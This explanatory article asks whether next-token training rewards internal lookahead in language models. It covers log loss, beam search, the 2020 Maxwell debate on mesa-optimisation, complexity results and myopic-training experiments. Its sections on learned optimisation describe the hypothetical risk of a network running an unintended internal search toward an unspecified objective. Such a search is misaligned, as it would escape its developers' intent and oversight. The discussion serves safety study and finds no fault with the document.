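# Does next-token prediction reward lookahead inside language models, and would constraints remove it or move it?

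## What next-token prediction, beam search, lookahead and pondering mean

A language model is a computer program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of existing writing to predict, at every point, the next piece from the text before it. Each prediction covers only the next piece, but good predictions often depend on where the text is heading. In 2020, a discussion among people concerned with AI safety raised two questions that researchers are still working on. Does this training reward a network for working out possible continuations internally before it makes a prediction? And if developers changed the training to discourage that, would the computation disappear or come back in another form?

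### Next-token prediction and its score

Tokens are words or parts of words. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe next-token prediction as learning the distribution $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1 \cdots x_t)$, the probability of each possible token at position t+1 given all the tokens before it. The output at each position is therefore a probability for every token in the vocabulary, not a single chosen token.

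The usual score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If a training text reads "the kettle began to boil", and the model gave "began" a probability of 0.25, "to" 0.8 and "boil" 0.5, the three losses are 1.39, 0.22 and 0.69 using natural logarithms, totalling 2.30 and averaging 0.77. The product of the three probabilities is 0.1, whose negative logarithm is also 2.30. Lowering the average log loss is therefore equivalent to raising the probability the model gives to whole stretches of real text, even though each token is scored separately. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which calculates whether raising or lowering each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) would reduce the loss, then moves each weight slightly in that direction.

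Log loss also punishes overconfidence. If "boil" follows "the kettle began to" in 70 texts out of 100, a model that gives it a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, counting all other words as one alternative. A model that gives it 0.9 has a higher average loss, 0.76. A model gets the lowest loss by matching the true frequencies, so training rewards accurate probabilities and gives no extra reward for committing to the most likely word.

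Throughout this training, the model predicts from the true text and never from its own output, which researchers call teacher forcing. If the model favours "whistle" after "began to" but the author wrote "boil", the next prediction still starts from "began to boil". The model's predictions don't affect the text it must predict later, so it gains nothing by steering towards passages that are easy to predict. Whatever lookahead this training rewards is therefore lookahead about what an author wrote. But when somebody uses the finished model to write, each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so an internal expectation about a later word can help to bring that word about.

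### One forward pass

Nearly all the models at issue are transformers, networks that handle text as a row of positions, one per token. A forward pass is one run through the network's layers at one position. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that a transformer, unlike a human speaker, spends a fixed amount of processing on each token. The pass begins by turning the token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then performs what Wu and colleagues describe as a "read" followed by a "compute". The read is attention, which fetches information from other positions, and the compute is ordinary network arithmetic on whatever the position now holds. After the last layer, a final step converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

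With attention, the state of position i after layer k depends only on the states of positions 1 to i after layer k−1, so a position never receives information from later in the text. Attention is also the only route by which information passes between positions. Rofin and colleagues rely on this fact to work out which parts of training produce which parts of a network.

The rule limits how many sequential steps the network can compute before making a prediction. In a two-layer network, position 50 can read from all 49 positions before it, but no chain of dependent steps can run through more than two layers. A longer text provides more intermediate results in parallel without lengthening the chain. The network can get past this limit by generating a token, which re-enters at the first layer so that the next pass can build on it through every layer. However, a single token carries very little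 information compared with the list of numbers that produced it.

### Beam search

A model that outputs probabilities still needs a rule for turning them into text. The simplest is greedy choice, which takes the most probable token each time. It can miss the most probable phrase. Imagine a model continuing "He wrote her a" by two words, with these made-up probabilities:

| First word | Its probability | Likeliest second word | Probability given the first | Probability of both |
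|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 0.45 | from | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| long | 0.35 | letter | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| cheque | 0.20 | for | 0.70 | 0.14 |

Greedy choice takes "letter", then "from", and ends with a phrase of probability 0.18. Beam search keeps several partial continuations at each step. With a width of 2, it keeps the two most probable first words, "letter" and "long", and drops "cheque". It then extends each with every possible second word, multiplies the probabilities, and keeps the two most probable phrases, "long letter" at 0.28 and "letter from" at 0.18. Beam search finds the more probable phrase because it kept "long" after the first step, while greedy choice kept only "letter".

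Dropping "cheque" was harmless here, because no phrase can be more probable than its first word, and the 0.20 for "cheque" is already below the 0.28 for a surviving phrase. Over ten words, however, every surviving phrase might fall well below 0.20, and the most probable phrase could then be one that began with "cheque". Beam search therefore only approximates checking every phrase, but it takes less computation.

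Every number in the table could be exactly right. If authors write "letter" next 45 per cent of the time, a model that reports 0.45 is correct, and the greedy writer's problem is how it uses the prediction. Beam search in this ordinary sense is used when running a trained model, not when training it. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare put it under inference, among the methods for finding the best answer from an existing model. An outside program runs the search by calling the network repeatedly. The example takes three forward passes, one for the first word and one for each of the two candidates kept. A network that did something similar internally would have to hold, extend and compare the candidates within the layers of a single pass.

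### Lookahead, learned heuristics and mesa-optimisation

Lookahead inside a network means computing something about possible later tokens in order to predict the next one better. For example, after "she peeled", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows. A network might look one word ahead by first computing rough probabilities for that noun, say 0.5 for "orange", 0.2 for "onion" and 0.3 for "potato". It could then add the first two to give "an" a probability of 0.7 if the next word is "a" or "an".

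The network could also produce the same 0.7 without lookahead. If seven out of ten articles after "peeled" in the training text were "an", the network could have stored that ratio, without representing any noun at run time. A stored rule like this, which gives the result of lookahead without considering alternatives, is a learned heuristic. Both methods give the same output on familiar sentences, so telling them apart requires either testing an unfamiliar sentence, where the stored ratio no longer fits, or inspecting the network's internal activity.

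Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, base their account of mesa-optimisation on the same contrast between behaviour and mechanism. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through candidates, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. When it produces a network that itself runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimiser. They compare this roughly to evolution, which gave plants fixed heuristics but gave humans brains that also pursue their own goals.

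The base objective is what training selects for, which here is low log loss. The mesa-objective is the criterion the internal search uses. Nobody specifies this criterion; it is whatever happened to perform well in training. Under this definition, an internal beam search would count as mesa-optimisation, with continuations as its candidates and phrase probability as its criterion. The table above shows that phrase probability and next-word accuracy can favour different words. Adding up odds over a few likely nouns is harder to classify, because it considers alternatives without selecting a best one.

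The definition covers internal search whether or not it is harmful or misdirected. A commenter asked John Maxwell, whose post opened the debate, whether he meant any inner optimiser or only one at odds with its surroundings, and he said he meant any (*All of A Ray's Comments + Replies*). He also treated mesa-optimisation as a matter of degree, so a network might do a little of it, or do it crudely. This standard is looser than the 2019 definition and probably more practical for a network with a few dozen layers.

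Pondering means spending extra computation before a prediction, whether or not that computation concerns the future. A standard transformer cannot do this within a single pass, because it runs the same layers to complete "once upon a" as to produce the last digit of a long sum. It needs an addition, for example filler tokens that provide more positions to compute in before the answer is due, or a mechanism by which the network learns when to stop. A model that takes longer over 48 times 67 is pondering, but this involves no lookahead. In the article example, the model looks ahead within one ordinary pass, so it does not ponder.

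### Preparation for later tokens

Lookahead serves the prediction that the network is making now. A network can also prepare for later tokens by computing something at one position because it will help at later ones. For example, in "The bill was 48 dollars, six friends split it, and each paid", predicting "and" at the comma after "split it" requires no arithmetic. But if the network divides 48 by 6 at that comma anyway, it can retrieve the 8 through attention at "paid" and use the layers there for other work.

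It may seem odd that training on the next token alone could produce such a thing. Wu and colleagues show where the pressure comes from. The network uses one set of weights θ at every position. Write $\theta_i$ for those weights in their use at position i, and $\ell_j$ for the expected loss at position j. The total gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, is then

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

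When i equals j, the term changes the computation at position j to improve the prediction made there. When i is less than j, it changes the computation at the earlier position i to improve the later prediction at j. These cross terms exist because position j reads from position i through attention. Although each loss covers only one next token, training on their sum also trains earlier positions to compute information that helps later predictions.

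Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an earlier position may already hold a result that helps with a later prediction. In pre-caching, later losses train the network to compute a feature that is no use for the current prediction; the division at the comma would be an example. Breadcrumbs are features that the network computes for the current prediction and that also happen to help with later ones. If a network works out that "orange" is likely in order to choose "an", it can reuse that expectation to predict the noun, and it didn't need later losses to learn to compute it.

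A model applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that training develops because it helps at one position will tend to run at others too, including ones where it does nothing for the next token. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. Finding a feature with no present use is therefore not enough to show pre-caching, because the feature could be a by-product of weights that are useful elsewhere in the text.

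Neither lookahead nor pre-caching implies the other. The article case needs no pre-caching, because the whole computation can take place at one position and reduce the loss at that position. The restaurant bill needs no lookahead in the sense used here, because the division does not help predict the word "and". An experiment that removes the reward for pre-caching would therefore leave a reward for lookahead in place. Similarly, a network that pre-caches heavily might never weigh one continuation against another.

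A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activations. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes could partly predict tokens beyond the next one. This result fits lookahead, pre-caching and breadcrumbs equally well. It could also arise just because the information needed for the next word is correlated with the words after it, as it very often is in ordinary prose.

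### Where the question comes from

Maxwell posted "Why GPT wants to mesa-optimize & how we might change this" on LessWrong on 19 September 2020, according to the forum's *Mesa-Optimization* page. Maxwell argued that next-token prediction gives a network, such as one of OpenAI's GPT language models, a reason to develop something like beam search internally, and sketched training rules meant to remove that reason. A Ray, who has described working on safety at OpenAI, replied with a warning of having only about eight months' experience in language modelling. A Ray claimed that every training objective that scores better predictions higher will "incentivize some sort of lookahead/pondering", and that a rule against lookahead resembling beam search would lead the model to learn a kind of lookahead or pondering that beam search does not capture. Both claims were expectations without experimental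 support, and they group lookahead with pondering, although the evidence for each may well differ.

Maxwell worried that a network might learn to search in order to predict text, then reuse that ability elsewhere. Neither writer was troubled by a network that merely chooses its articles well. If the training text contains chess problems that state a position and announce that black wins in six moves, a network that could search internally through possible games would predict the printed solutions better. Training would therefore favour a capacity for planning that nobody had asked for. The same search routine might then work in other settings and with other criteria, including harmful ones. A stored rule about which words are hard to rhyme carries much less of that risk because it has few other uses. Hubinger and colleagues had described this danger the year before as unintended optimisation,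 in which a system may run a powerful search that its programmers never intended. They added that the conditions under which training produces such systems were very poorly understood.

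## The argument that better prediction rewards lookahead, and the objections

Maxwell's argument about training starts with an example of text generation, a short poem about cheese. The first two lines rhyme "white" with "night", and the third begins "Cheddar is". Maxwell supposes that a decent language model would give "orange" the highest probability as the next word. Almost nothing rhymes with "orange", so a program that always picks the most likely word would have almost no way to complete the next rhyme. Beam search can avoid this if it keeps "marigold" as an alternative for long enough to find a good line that rhymes with it.

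So far the argument covers only the use of a finished model, but Maxwell extended it to training. Suppose the training text contains the poem, and the poet wrote "marigold" and ended the next line in "old". Maxwell compared two predictors just after "Cheddar is". One is the ordinary model. The other, which he called beam search amplified, runs beam search with the ordinary model, takes the distribution of first words among the surviving completions, and averages it with the ordinary model's own distribution. Many completions continue the poem well from "marigold" and few do so from "orange", so the beam-amplified model gives "marigold" a higher probability than the ordinary model does and gets a lower loss. Maxwell concluded that training pushes the network towards internal structure that would predict as the beam-amplified model does.

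Maxwell also thought that beam search would be unusually easy for a transformer to learn. Most optimisation methods need a long chain of steps, but a forward pass has room for only a few. Beam search needs few steps, and a layer already does something similar when it fetches high-scoring information, works on it and passes it on. He did not know how often such situations arise in real text, and he allowed that learning which words are easy to rhyme might usually be simpler.

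### The poem with numbers

Some made-up numbers show how large the reward could be. Say the model's first guess gives "orange" 0.50 and "marigold" 0.05, with the rest going to other words. The chance that a decent rhyming line can follow is 0.01 for "orange" and 0.40 for "marigold". The chance that this author insists on rhyme is 0.9, since the first two lines rhymed. If the author insists, each word counts only to the extent that a rhyming line can follow it. If not, the first guess stands. The new weights are

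$$\text{orange: } 0.50 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) = 0.0545$$

$$\text{marigold: } 0.05 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.40) = 0.0230$$

If we count only "orange" and "marigold", the probability of "marigold" rises from 0.09 to 0.30, and the log loss when the poet writes "marigold" falls from about 2.40 to 1.21. "Orange" is still more likely, but by much less.

If the poet had written "orange", the adjustment would have raised the loss from 0.10 to 0.35. Because the adjustment lowers the loss by 1.18 when the poet writes "marigold" and raises it by 0.26 when the poet writes "orange", it lowers the average loss only if poets in this position choose "marigold" more than about 18 per cent of the time. A single poem is therefore weak evidence that training rewards the adjustment. Training rewards it if, across all the text, later constraints like rhyme influence writers' choices often enough for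 the adjustment to lower the average loss.

This calculation supports Maxwell's conclusion, but it isn't a beam search. It uses the total probability that some rhyming line will work, whereas beam search looks for the single most probable continuation. A model could get the figures of 0.01 and 0.40 from a learned heuristic about rhymes as easily as by trying out possible lines.

### A perfect predictor has nothing to gain

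Two commenters on Maxwell's post, writing as capybaralet and nostalgebraist, objected that the correct next-word probability already takes the future into account. This follows from an elementary identity. Write x for the text so far, w for a candidate next token, and c for everything that might come after w. Then

$$p(w \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(w, c \mid x),$$

so the probability of a word is the total probability of all the texts that begin with it. In the earlier example of a model continuing "He wrote her a", the 0.45 for "letter" consists of 0.18 for "letter from" and 0.27 for every other phrase that starts with "letter". If 0.45 is right, no amount of looking ahead can improve it.

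Looking ahead can make prediction worse. In that example, beam search kept "long letter" at 0.28 and "letter from" at 0.18. Weighted by these probabilities, the first words of its completions favour "long" over "letter" by about 61 to 39. A beam-amplified model might average these figures equally with the correct probabilities, giving "letter" 0.42, "long" 0.48 and "cheque" 0.10. Its average loss would then rise from 1.05 to 1.11.

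Maxwell replied that a perfect predictor cannot be improved, and that his argument concerned imperfect ones, which include every network during and after training. capybaralet had already partly conceded this, noting that a network might sometimes approximate a beam search to estimate the right probability efficiently in one pass. Maxwell's reply is sound but limited.

But the identity also holds for bad predictors. If a poor model samples a million continuations from its own probabilities, the frequencies of the first words will reproduce the probabilities it started with, including the mistakes. Averaging over its own forecasts therefore gives a model no new information. Lookahead helps only when it adds something that the first guess left out. In the poem, this is a judgement about the finished couplet. A model may be able to detect a failed rhyme once the couplet is complete, without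 having allowed for that failure when it gave "orange" a high probability. Beam search also gives a different answer from the plain average, but because it selects words that lead to at least one very probable continuation. That continuation can be probable because it rhymes well or because it is a cliché.

nostalgebraist also doubted that a network's computation would divide neatly into a naive predictor and a lookahead routine on top of it, given the small benefit and the many parameters that an internal beam search would need. This seems to be the weakest joint in Maxwell's argument. Gradient descent does not compare an ordinary model with a beam-amplified one and choose the better. It compares the present weights with very slightly different ones, and a useful search routine might not be reachable by small steps that each lower the loss. When another commenter pressed him on this, Maxwell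 answered that the outcome probably depends on complicated details of the loss, and that hoping training won't stumble on lookahead is a poor safety plan. That is a fair argument for caution, but it doesn't tell anyone how likely the outcome is.

### Forecasts of text go wrong within a few words

nostalgebraist's other objection compared language to the weather. Even the best possible forecaster loses accuracy quickly with each further step, so chaining its predictions to a few times their useful range gives little better than guesswork. Text behaves this way partly because people write to tell readers things that the readers could not have worked out from the first half. The model also has only the text, so it doesn't know who wrote it. A byline doesn't settle the matter, since a page signed "Julius Caesar" could come from the Roman general or from somebody on a forum. Somebody who could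 predict exactly what any given person would say next would still not know which person to predict. "Orange" might even be a good guess, if the author was making a point about words that are hard to rhyme.

Accuracy does fall steeply with distance. If a predictor's top guess for the next word is right 40 per cent of the time, and we treat the words as independent, its top guesses for the next five words are all right only about 1 per cent of the time. In the cheese poem, the rhyme comes seven words after "marigold".

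Maxwell answered that lookahead does not have to be accurate, as long as it improves the next-word probabilities. The numbers above support this. Lowering the probability of "orange" takes only a rough idea of how easily a rhyming line could follow. It doesn't require foreseeing the poet's actual next line, which warns against letting the cheese get too old. Similarly, weather forecasters can't say in January whether it will rain on 14 July, but they can say that July will be warmer.

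Text also differs from weather in that writers have aims, which favours lookahead. Du, Mei and Eisner (2023), in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, argued that language is goal-directed behaviour, so the simplest explanation of a word may be what the writer wanted the whole utterance to achieve. Their examples of such aims include grammatical form, rhyme and getting a message across. A predictor that ignores the aim has to learn the aim's effects separately for each word, which may take far more data.

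Du and colleagues then distinguished two ways that an agent that acts on goals can choose its next action. It can plan ahead, as in ordinary chess, or it can consult a large lookup table or trained network that "essentially stores the results that would be obtained by planning ahead", as in speed chess. A predictor of such an agent must also use one method or the other. Planning takes time at every prediction, while storage takes space and training. So the fact that writers plan doesn't show that a model of them must plan. Du and colleagues thought that even human speakers probably look ahead only a little, because they speak in real time.

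The weather objection is best read as a limit on how far ahead it is useful to look. Lookahead helps less as the relevant future gets further away, and how fast the benefit shrinks depends on the text. The printed solution to a chess problem may be predictable for several moves because the moves are forced, but a stranger's anecdote is harder to predict far ahead.

### People do not write the most probable text

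Maxwell raised another objection to his own argument. Beam search looks for highly probable text, but human writing is full of small surprises. If a person's next word often doesn't begin a highly probable passage, finding such passages may not help predict that word.

Text chosen for its high overall probability differs greatly from text people write. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 Large the start of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and continued it using beam search with a width of 32. The continuation soon repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With widths of 64 or more, the search ended the text immediately. Token probabilities rose and fell sharply in human text but stayed high throughout beam-search text. The researchers also found a feedback loop in which most phrases they tried,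 even randomly chosen ones, became more probable with each repetition.

Machine translation had seemed the favourable case, because the source sentence leaves much less freedom about what to write. Beam search does work there, but for a strange reason. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) devised a search guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality with BLEU, a standard score for overlap with a human translation.

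| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable output | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model's most probable translation was empty for just over half of the sentences, and for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens. Multiplying probabilities favours short outputs. A good 20-word translation whose words each have a probability of 0.7 has a total probability of 0.0008, so it loses to the empty translation if the model assigns a probability of even 0.001 to stopping immediately. Beam search produced good translations because it failed to find the most probable outputs.

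These results weaken Maxwell's argument less than they might seem to, because endless repetition and empty translations are faults in finished outputs. His argument uses only the first words of completions, over a range that may be too short for repetition to develop. Maxwell noted that beam search could improve next-word prediction while still producing dull text, and these results don't rule that out.

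They do suggest that training would reward a different kind of lookahead from beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so a network that ran one internally and based its predictions on the result would give too much probability to words that lead to predictable passages, which would raise its log loss. Useful lookahead would instead add up the probabilities of many continuations, including individually improbable ones, as the calculation for the poem did. Any training rule that detects lookahead by its resemblance to beam search could miss this.

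Maxwell also noticed that OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 didn't offer beam search. He suggested, apparently half in jest, that GPT-3 might not benefit from it because it was already looking ahead internally. A more ordinary explanation is that beam search tends to produce repetitive text, as Holtzman and colleagues had documented in GPT-2.

### A stored rule may cost less than a search

Even if training rewards the effects of lookahead, a network may produce them without looking ahead, using fewer resources. For rhyme, it could store one number per token for how easy it is to rhyme with a line ending in that token. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require 50,000 numbers, while GPT-3 has 175 billion weights.

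A transformer can't easily search through candidate words at a single position, because each layer applies its weights only once to that position's one list of numbers. A layer can't run the same circuit first on "orange" and then on "marigold", as a loop in an ordinary program could. To judge both words, it needs two copies of the circuit in its weights, and ten copies for ten words. Spreading the work over several layers doesn't help much, because each layer has its own weights and so needs its own copy. If the candidates are already in the text, as in a multiple-choice question, one circuit can judge each at its own position, because all positions share the same weights. This doesn't work for the possible endings of an unwritten line, which aren't in the text.

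A network also cannot contain several full copies of itself, which an exact internal version of beam search would require. If a 48-layer network chose its next word by also predicting the three words after it, and divided its layers equally among the four words, it would have 12 layers for each. An internal search would therefore rely on much cruder predictions than the network can make when it uses all its layers for one word.

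Maxwell also responded to the objection that lookahead takes too many resources. A general routine can take fewer parameters than many special rules, so one lookahead circuit that served for rhymes, plots and chess problems might be worthwhile even if each use could be handled separately with fewer parameters. He added that lookahead might emerge during a period of training when it was useful and later serve other purposes. This second point depends on the first, because a circuit that handles only rhymes can't be reused for other tasks.

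Other designs lie between a stored rule and a search. One commenter suggested that GPT models use ideas that extend over many tokens, such as the cadence of a sentence or whether a story will end happily. The models would weigh several of these ideas in parallel and choose the word that fits. Maxwell classed such extended concepts as learned heuristics, which worried him less. When the commenter asked whether weighing them in parallel made GPT a mesa-optimiser, Maxwell said it depended on whether the mechanism looked more like beam search or like rules adapted to one domain.

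### Texts whose next token is hard to compute

Storage has limits, and Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved that for some texts they are severe. Their construction uses texts that each contain a logical formula followed by one solution to it. A formula might be

$$(A_1 \lor \lnot A_2 \lor A_3) \land (A_1 \lor \lnot A_4),$$

which requires that A₁ is true or A₂ is false or A₃ is true, and also that A₁ is true or A₄ is false. The string 1101 is a solution, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Anyone can check a complete text of this kind quickly, by putting the digits into the formula.

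Predicting the first digit is much harder because the model has to output a single probability that sums over every solution that could follow. All solutions to a formula are equally likely here, so the probability that the solution starts with 1 is the share of solutions in which A₁ is true. This formula has 16 possible assignments, of which 11 are solutions, and 8 of those start with 1, so the correct prediction is 8/11, or about 0.73. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, and no known method avoids exponential growth in computation in the hardest cases.

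Lin and colleagues showed that deciding whether such a probability is above zero can be as hard as deciding whether a formula has any solution, a standard hard problem in computer science. They assumed, as complexity theorists widely believe, that no method of manageable size solves such problems, even using answers worked out in advance. On this assumption, a standard next-token model cannot represent these texts correctly at all lengths, however much training data it has, unless its running time or number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. A related construction rules out even approximations within a fixed factor of the right probabilities.

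A large enough table could get around this by storing every answer up to a given length and looking each one up quickly, but its size would grow exponentially with that length. A model could also produce hidden intermediate symbols before each prediction. Lin and colleagues proved that this makes a model much more powerful, so the theorem supports the "pondering" half of A Ray's claim where an architecture allows pondering.

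It is much weaker evidence for internal search. A search within one forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation, so it would fail on the hardest formulas, just as a limited table would. The theorem also concerns worst cases and ever longer texts. Du and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the earlier one, called such distributions artificial, and Lin and colleagues did not know whether most texts that are easy to check have the same property. Their construction does show that next-token prediction can require information about the future that takes an extremely large amount of computation to obtain.

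They also experimented on ordinary text, adding to trained next-token models a second network that scores a whole passage and adjusts its probability up or down. The adjustment improved predictions slightly but reliably in every combination they tried of two kinds of network and three collections of text (Wikipedia articles, Yelp reviews and news). The trained models had evidently left some regularities of whole passages unused, though the second network may have helped partly by adding parameters. Maxwell had proposed a similar test of whether a beam-amplified GPT-2 would give real text a higher probability. Du and colleagues later built something closer to that proposal, a network that reads sampled continuations before each prediction, with mixed results.

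### Next-token scores as immediate reward plus future value

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct formal link between next-token prediction and planning. An energy-based model takes the future into account by construction, because it scores only complete texts. It converts these scores into probabilities by comparing all possible texts. The paper proves that every such model corresponds to exactly one next-token model with the same probabilities, and vice versa.

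To convert one into the other, they divide the score of a whole text into a reward r for each token. Let s be the text so far, y a candidate next token, and s⊕y the text with that token added. The score q that the next-token model must give to y is

$$q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V(s \oplus y), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{j} \exp q(s,j).$$

The first part is the immediate reward and V is the value of all the futures that y leaves open. If y ends the text, q is just r. The probability of y is exp(q(s,y) − V(s)). Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act for reward, call this the soft Bellman equation. It values a position by adding up all its futures, giving more weight to the better ones, while the ordinary Bellman equation counts only the best future.

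The cheese poem is a two-step example. The poet first picks a colour word, then writes a line that either rhymes or doesn't. The example is easiest to follow with the logarithms undone, so that adding r and V becomes multiplying their exponentials. The reward for the colour word is then the model's first guess, 0.50 or 0.05. The reward for a rhyming line is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 after "orange" and 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 after "marigold". The reward for a line without rhyme is 0.1 after either word. These rewards are scores, not probabilities, so they needn't add up to 1. The calculation starts from the end, with the value of the second step.

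| Colour word | Reward now, exp(r) | Rhyming line | Line without rhyme | Future value, exp(V) | Score, exp(q) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.0545 | 0.70 |
| marigold | 0.05 | 0.360 | 0.1 | 0.460 | 0.0230 | 0.30 |

These are the same weights as before. "Orange" has ten times the immediate reward, but "marigold" has more than four times the future value. A next-token model that gives these probabilities outputs only one word, but its scores include the prospects for the next line.

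Blondel and colleagues also proved that the two kinds of model reach the same lowest possible loss when trained on the same texts, and that teacher forcing is enough for the next-token model to reach it. In experiments with a vocabulary and texts small enough to compute everything exactly, the two models' losses stayed close throughout training and ended at the same minimum. This answers a criticism that Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan made in 2024, that teacher forcing is inherently short-sighted and so causes planning failures. If Blondel and colleagues are right, a model must already take the future into account to reach the lowest loss, and the failures come from the difficulty of reaching it.

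That difficulty may be severe. Converting next-token scores into rewards takes work proportional to the vocabulary times the length of the text, while converting rewards into next-token scores by brute force takes work that grows exponentially with length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and texts of ten tokens, the first takes 500,000 operations and the second about 10⁴⁷. Training on text avoids the explicit conversion, but the network must still approximate the future values from the past alone. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that q has to cover both the immediate score and a possibly very complex sum over futures. Their equivalence holds for models that can represent any function, and it leaves out the errors of real networks and training.

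### Searching and storing can earn the same loss

Blondel and colleagues describe the ideal next-token model as one that "inherently performs lookahead". Its probabilities do take possible continuations into account, but the model needn't look ahead to compute them. Their exact result treats the model's scores, q, as a table with one entry for every possible text and next token. Such a model looks up each score without considering any continuations at run time, yet it satisfies the soft Bellman equation exactly. A network that worked through possible continuations and reached the same scores would have the same loss on every text.

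So theory supports a narrower version of the claim that Maxwell and A Ray shared. When later text bears on the next word, log loss rewards a model for giving the probabilities that good lookahead would give. The reward is the same whether the network searches for those probabilities or has stored them. A Ray's claim about any objective that scores better predictions higher also needs a condition on the data, because the reward depends on the way people write as much as on the objective. If the text records fair coin tosses, the best prediction is always one half, and neither looking ahead nor thinking for longer can improve it.

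Whether a network searches or memorizes therefore depends on which computations its architecture can do easily and which solutions gradient descent can find. The list of English rhymes is short, so it would be surprising if a network searched for them when it could remember them. No list covers all the chess positions a network might encounter, so it could either search as far ahead as its layers allow or judge the position from general patterns, as a speed-chess player does. We can't tell from the loss alone which of these it has learned.

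## Training experiments that block preparation for later words

Researchers can't tell from the loss alone how a network makes its predictions, so they have changed the training and measured what the network can no longer do. So far they have mainly used this method to study preparation for later tokens. The reward for such preparation reaches the network only through attention between positions, so experimenters can block that reward without changing the rest of next-token prediction.

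### How myopic training works

In the restaurant bill example, a network early in training gives 8, each friend's share, a low probability at "paid". To find which weights to change, gradient descent works backwards from this error through the layers at "paid". The calculation branches at each attention step. One branch continues through the lower layers at "paid". The other goes to the earlier positions that attention read from, including the comma after "split it", and calculates how a different state there would have improved the later prediction. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights towards producing that state. Over many similar texts, this can train the network to divide 48 by 6 at the comma.

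Myopic training blocks gradients from the loss at one position to the computation at earlier positions. The network still reads from earlier positions, both during and after training, but the gradient calculation treats what it reads there as fixed. In Wu and colleagues' double sum of gradients, only the terms with i = j remain. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) discussed enforcing myopia in this way, and Wu and colleagues tested it the following year.

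A made-up example with two text positions shows how the myopia gap is measured. Let s be the amount of computation at the first position that prepares for the second. This preparation raises the first loss from 1 to 1 + s² and lowers the second from 2 to 2 − s. Normal training minimises the total, 3 + s² − s, which gives s = 0.5 and a total loss of 2.75. Myopic training adjusts the computation at the first position using only the first loss, so s falls to 0 and the total loss is 3. The myopia gap is the difference between the two totals, 0.25.

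For the general definition, write $\ell_i(\alpha, \theta)$ for the expected loss at position i when the earlier positions use weights α and position i uses weights θ. Wu and colleagues call weights $\tilde\theta$ myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \theta),$$

which means that no other weights would predict better at the current position, given the states that $\tilde\theta$ produces at earlier ones. The myopia gap is the lowest loss of any myopic model minus the lowest loss of any model:

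$$\min_{\tilde\theta\ \text{myopic}} \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \tilde\theta) - \min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell_i(\theta, \theta).$$

A small gap doesn't prove that a normal model prepares little. In the two-position case, giving up preparation costs the second position 0.5 and saves the first 0.25, and the gap is the difference between them. If both figures were large and nearly equal, the gap would be close to zero even though the network was preparing heavily. Wu and colleagues therefore also defined the local myopia bonus of a particular trained model θ\*:

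$$\max_{\theta} \sum_i \big[\ell_i(\theta^*, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \theta)\big].$$

This is how much better the model could predict if it kept the earlier states that θ\* produces but used all its present computation for the present token. In the two-position case it is 0.25, the amount by which preparation worsens prediction at the first position.

Wu and colleagues proved that gradient descent with the cut reaches myopic weights under certain conditions. One condition is a bowl-shaped loss, which real networks don't have. Experimenters also compare models after a fixed amount of training, so a measured gap between two models can partly reflect how fast each one learns.

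### A task built to reward preparation

Wu and colleagues began with an artificial task. At each position n, the network receives a random number $x_n$ from a bell curve and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It must output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n .$$

The network only has to copy the current number when the switch is off, but it must add up the sines of the previous ten numbers when the switch is on. The current number's sine is never part of the current answer, so computing it at the current position can only help with later answers. A two-layer network can compute one sine per position in its first layer, then fetch the previous ten sines and add them in its second. Without this preparation, it has to fetch the ten numbers and compute all their sines in the one remaining layer.

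Only a fraction p of positions require the sum, so Wu and colleagues divided the loss by p. A model that always outputs zero has a normalized loss of 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

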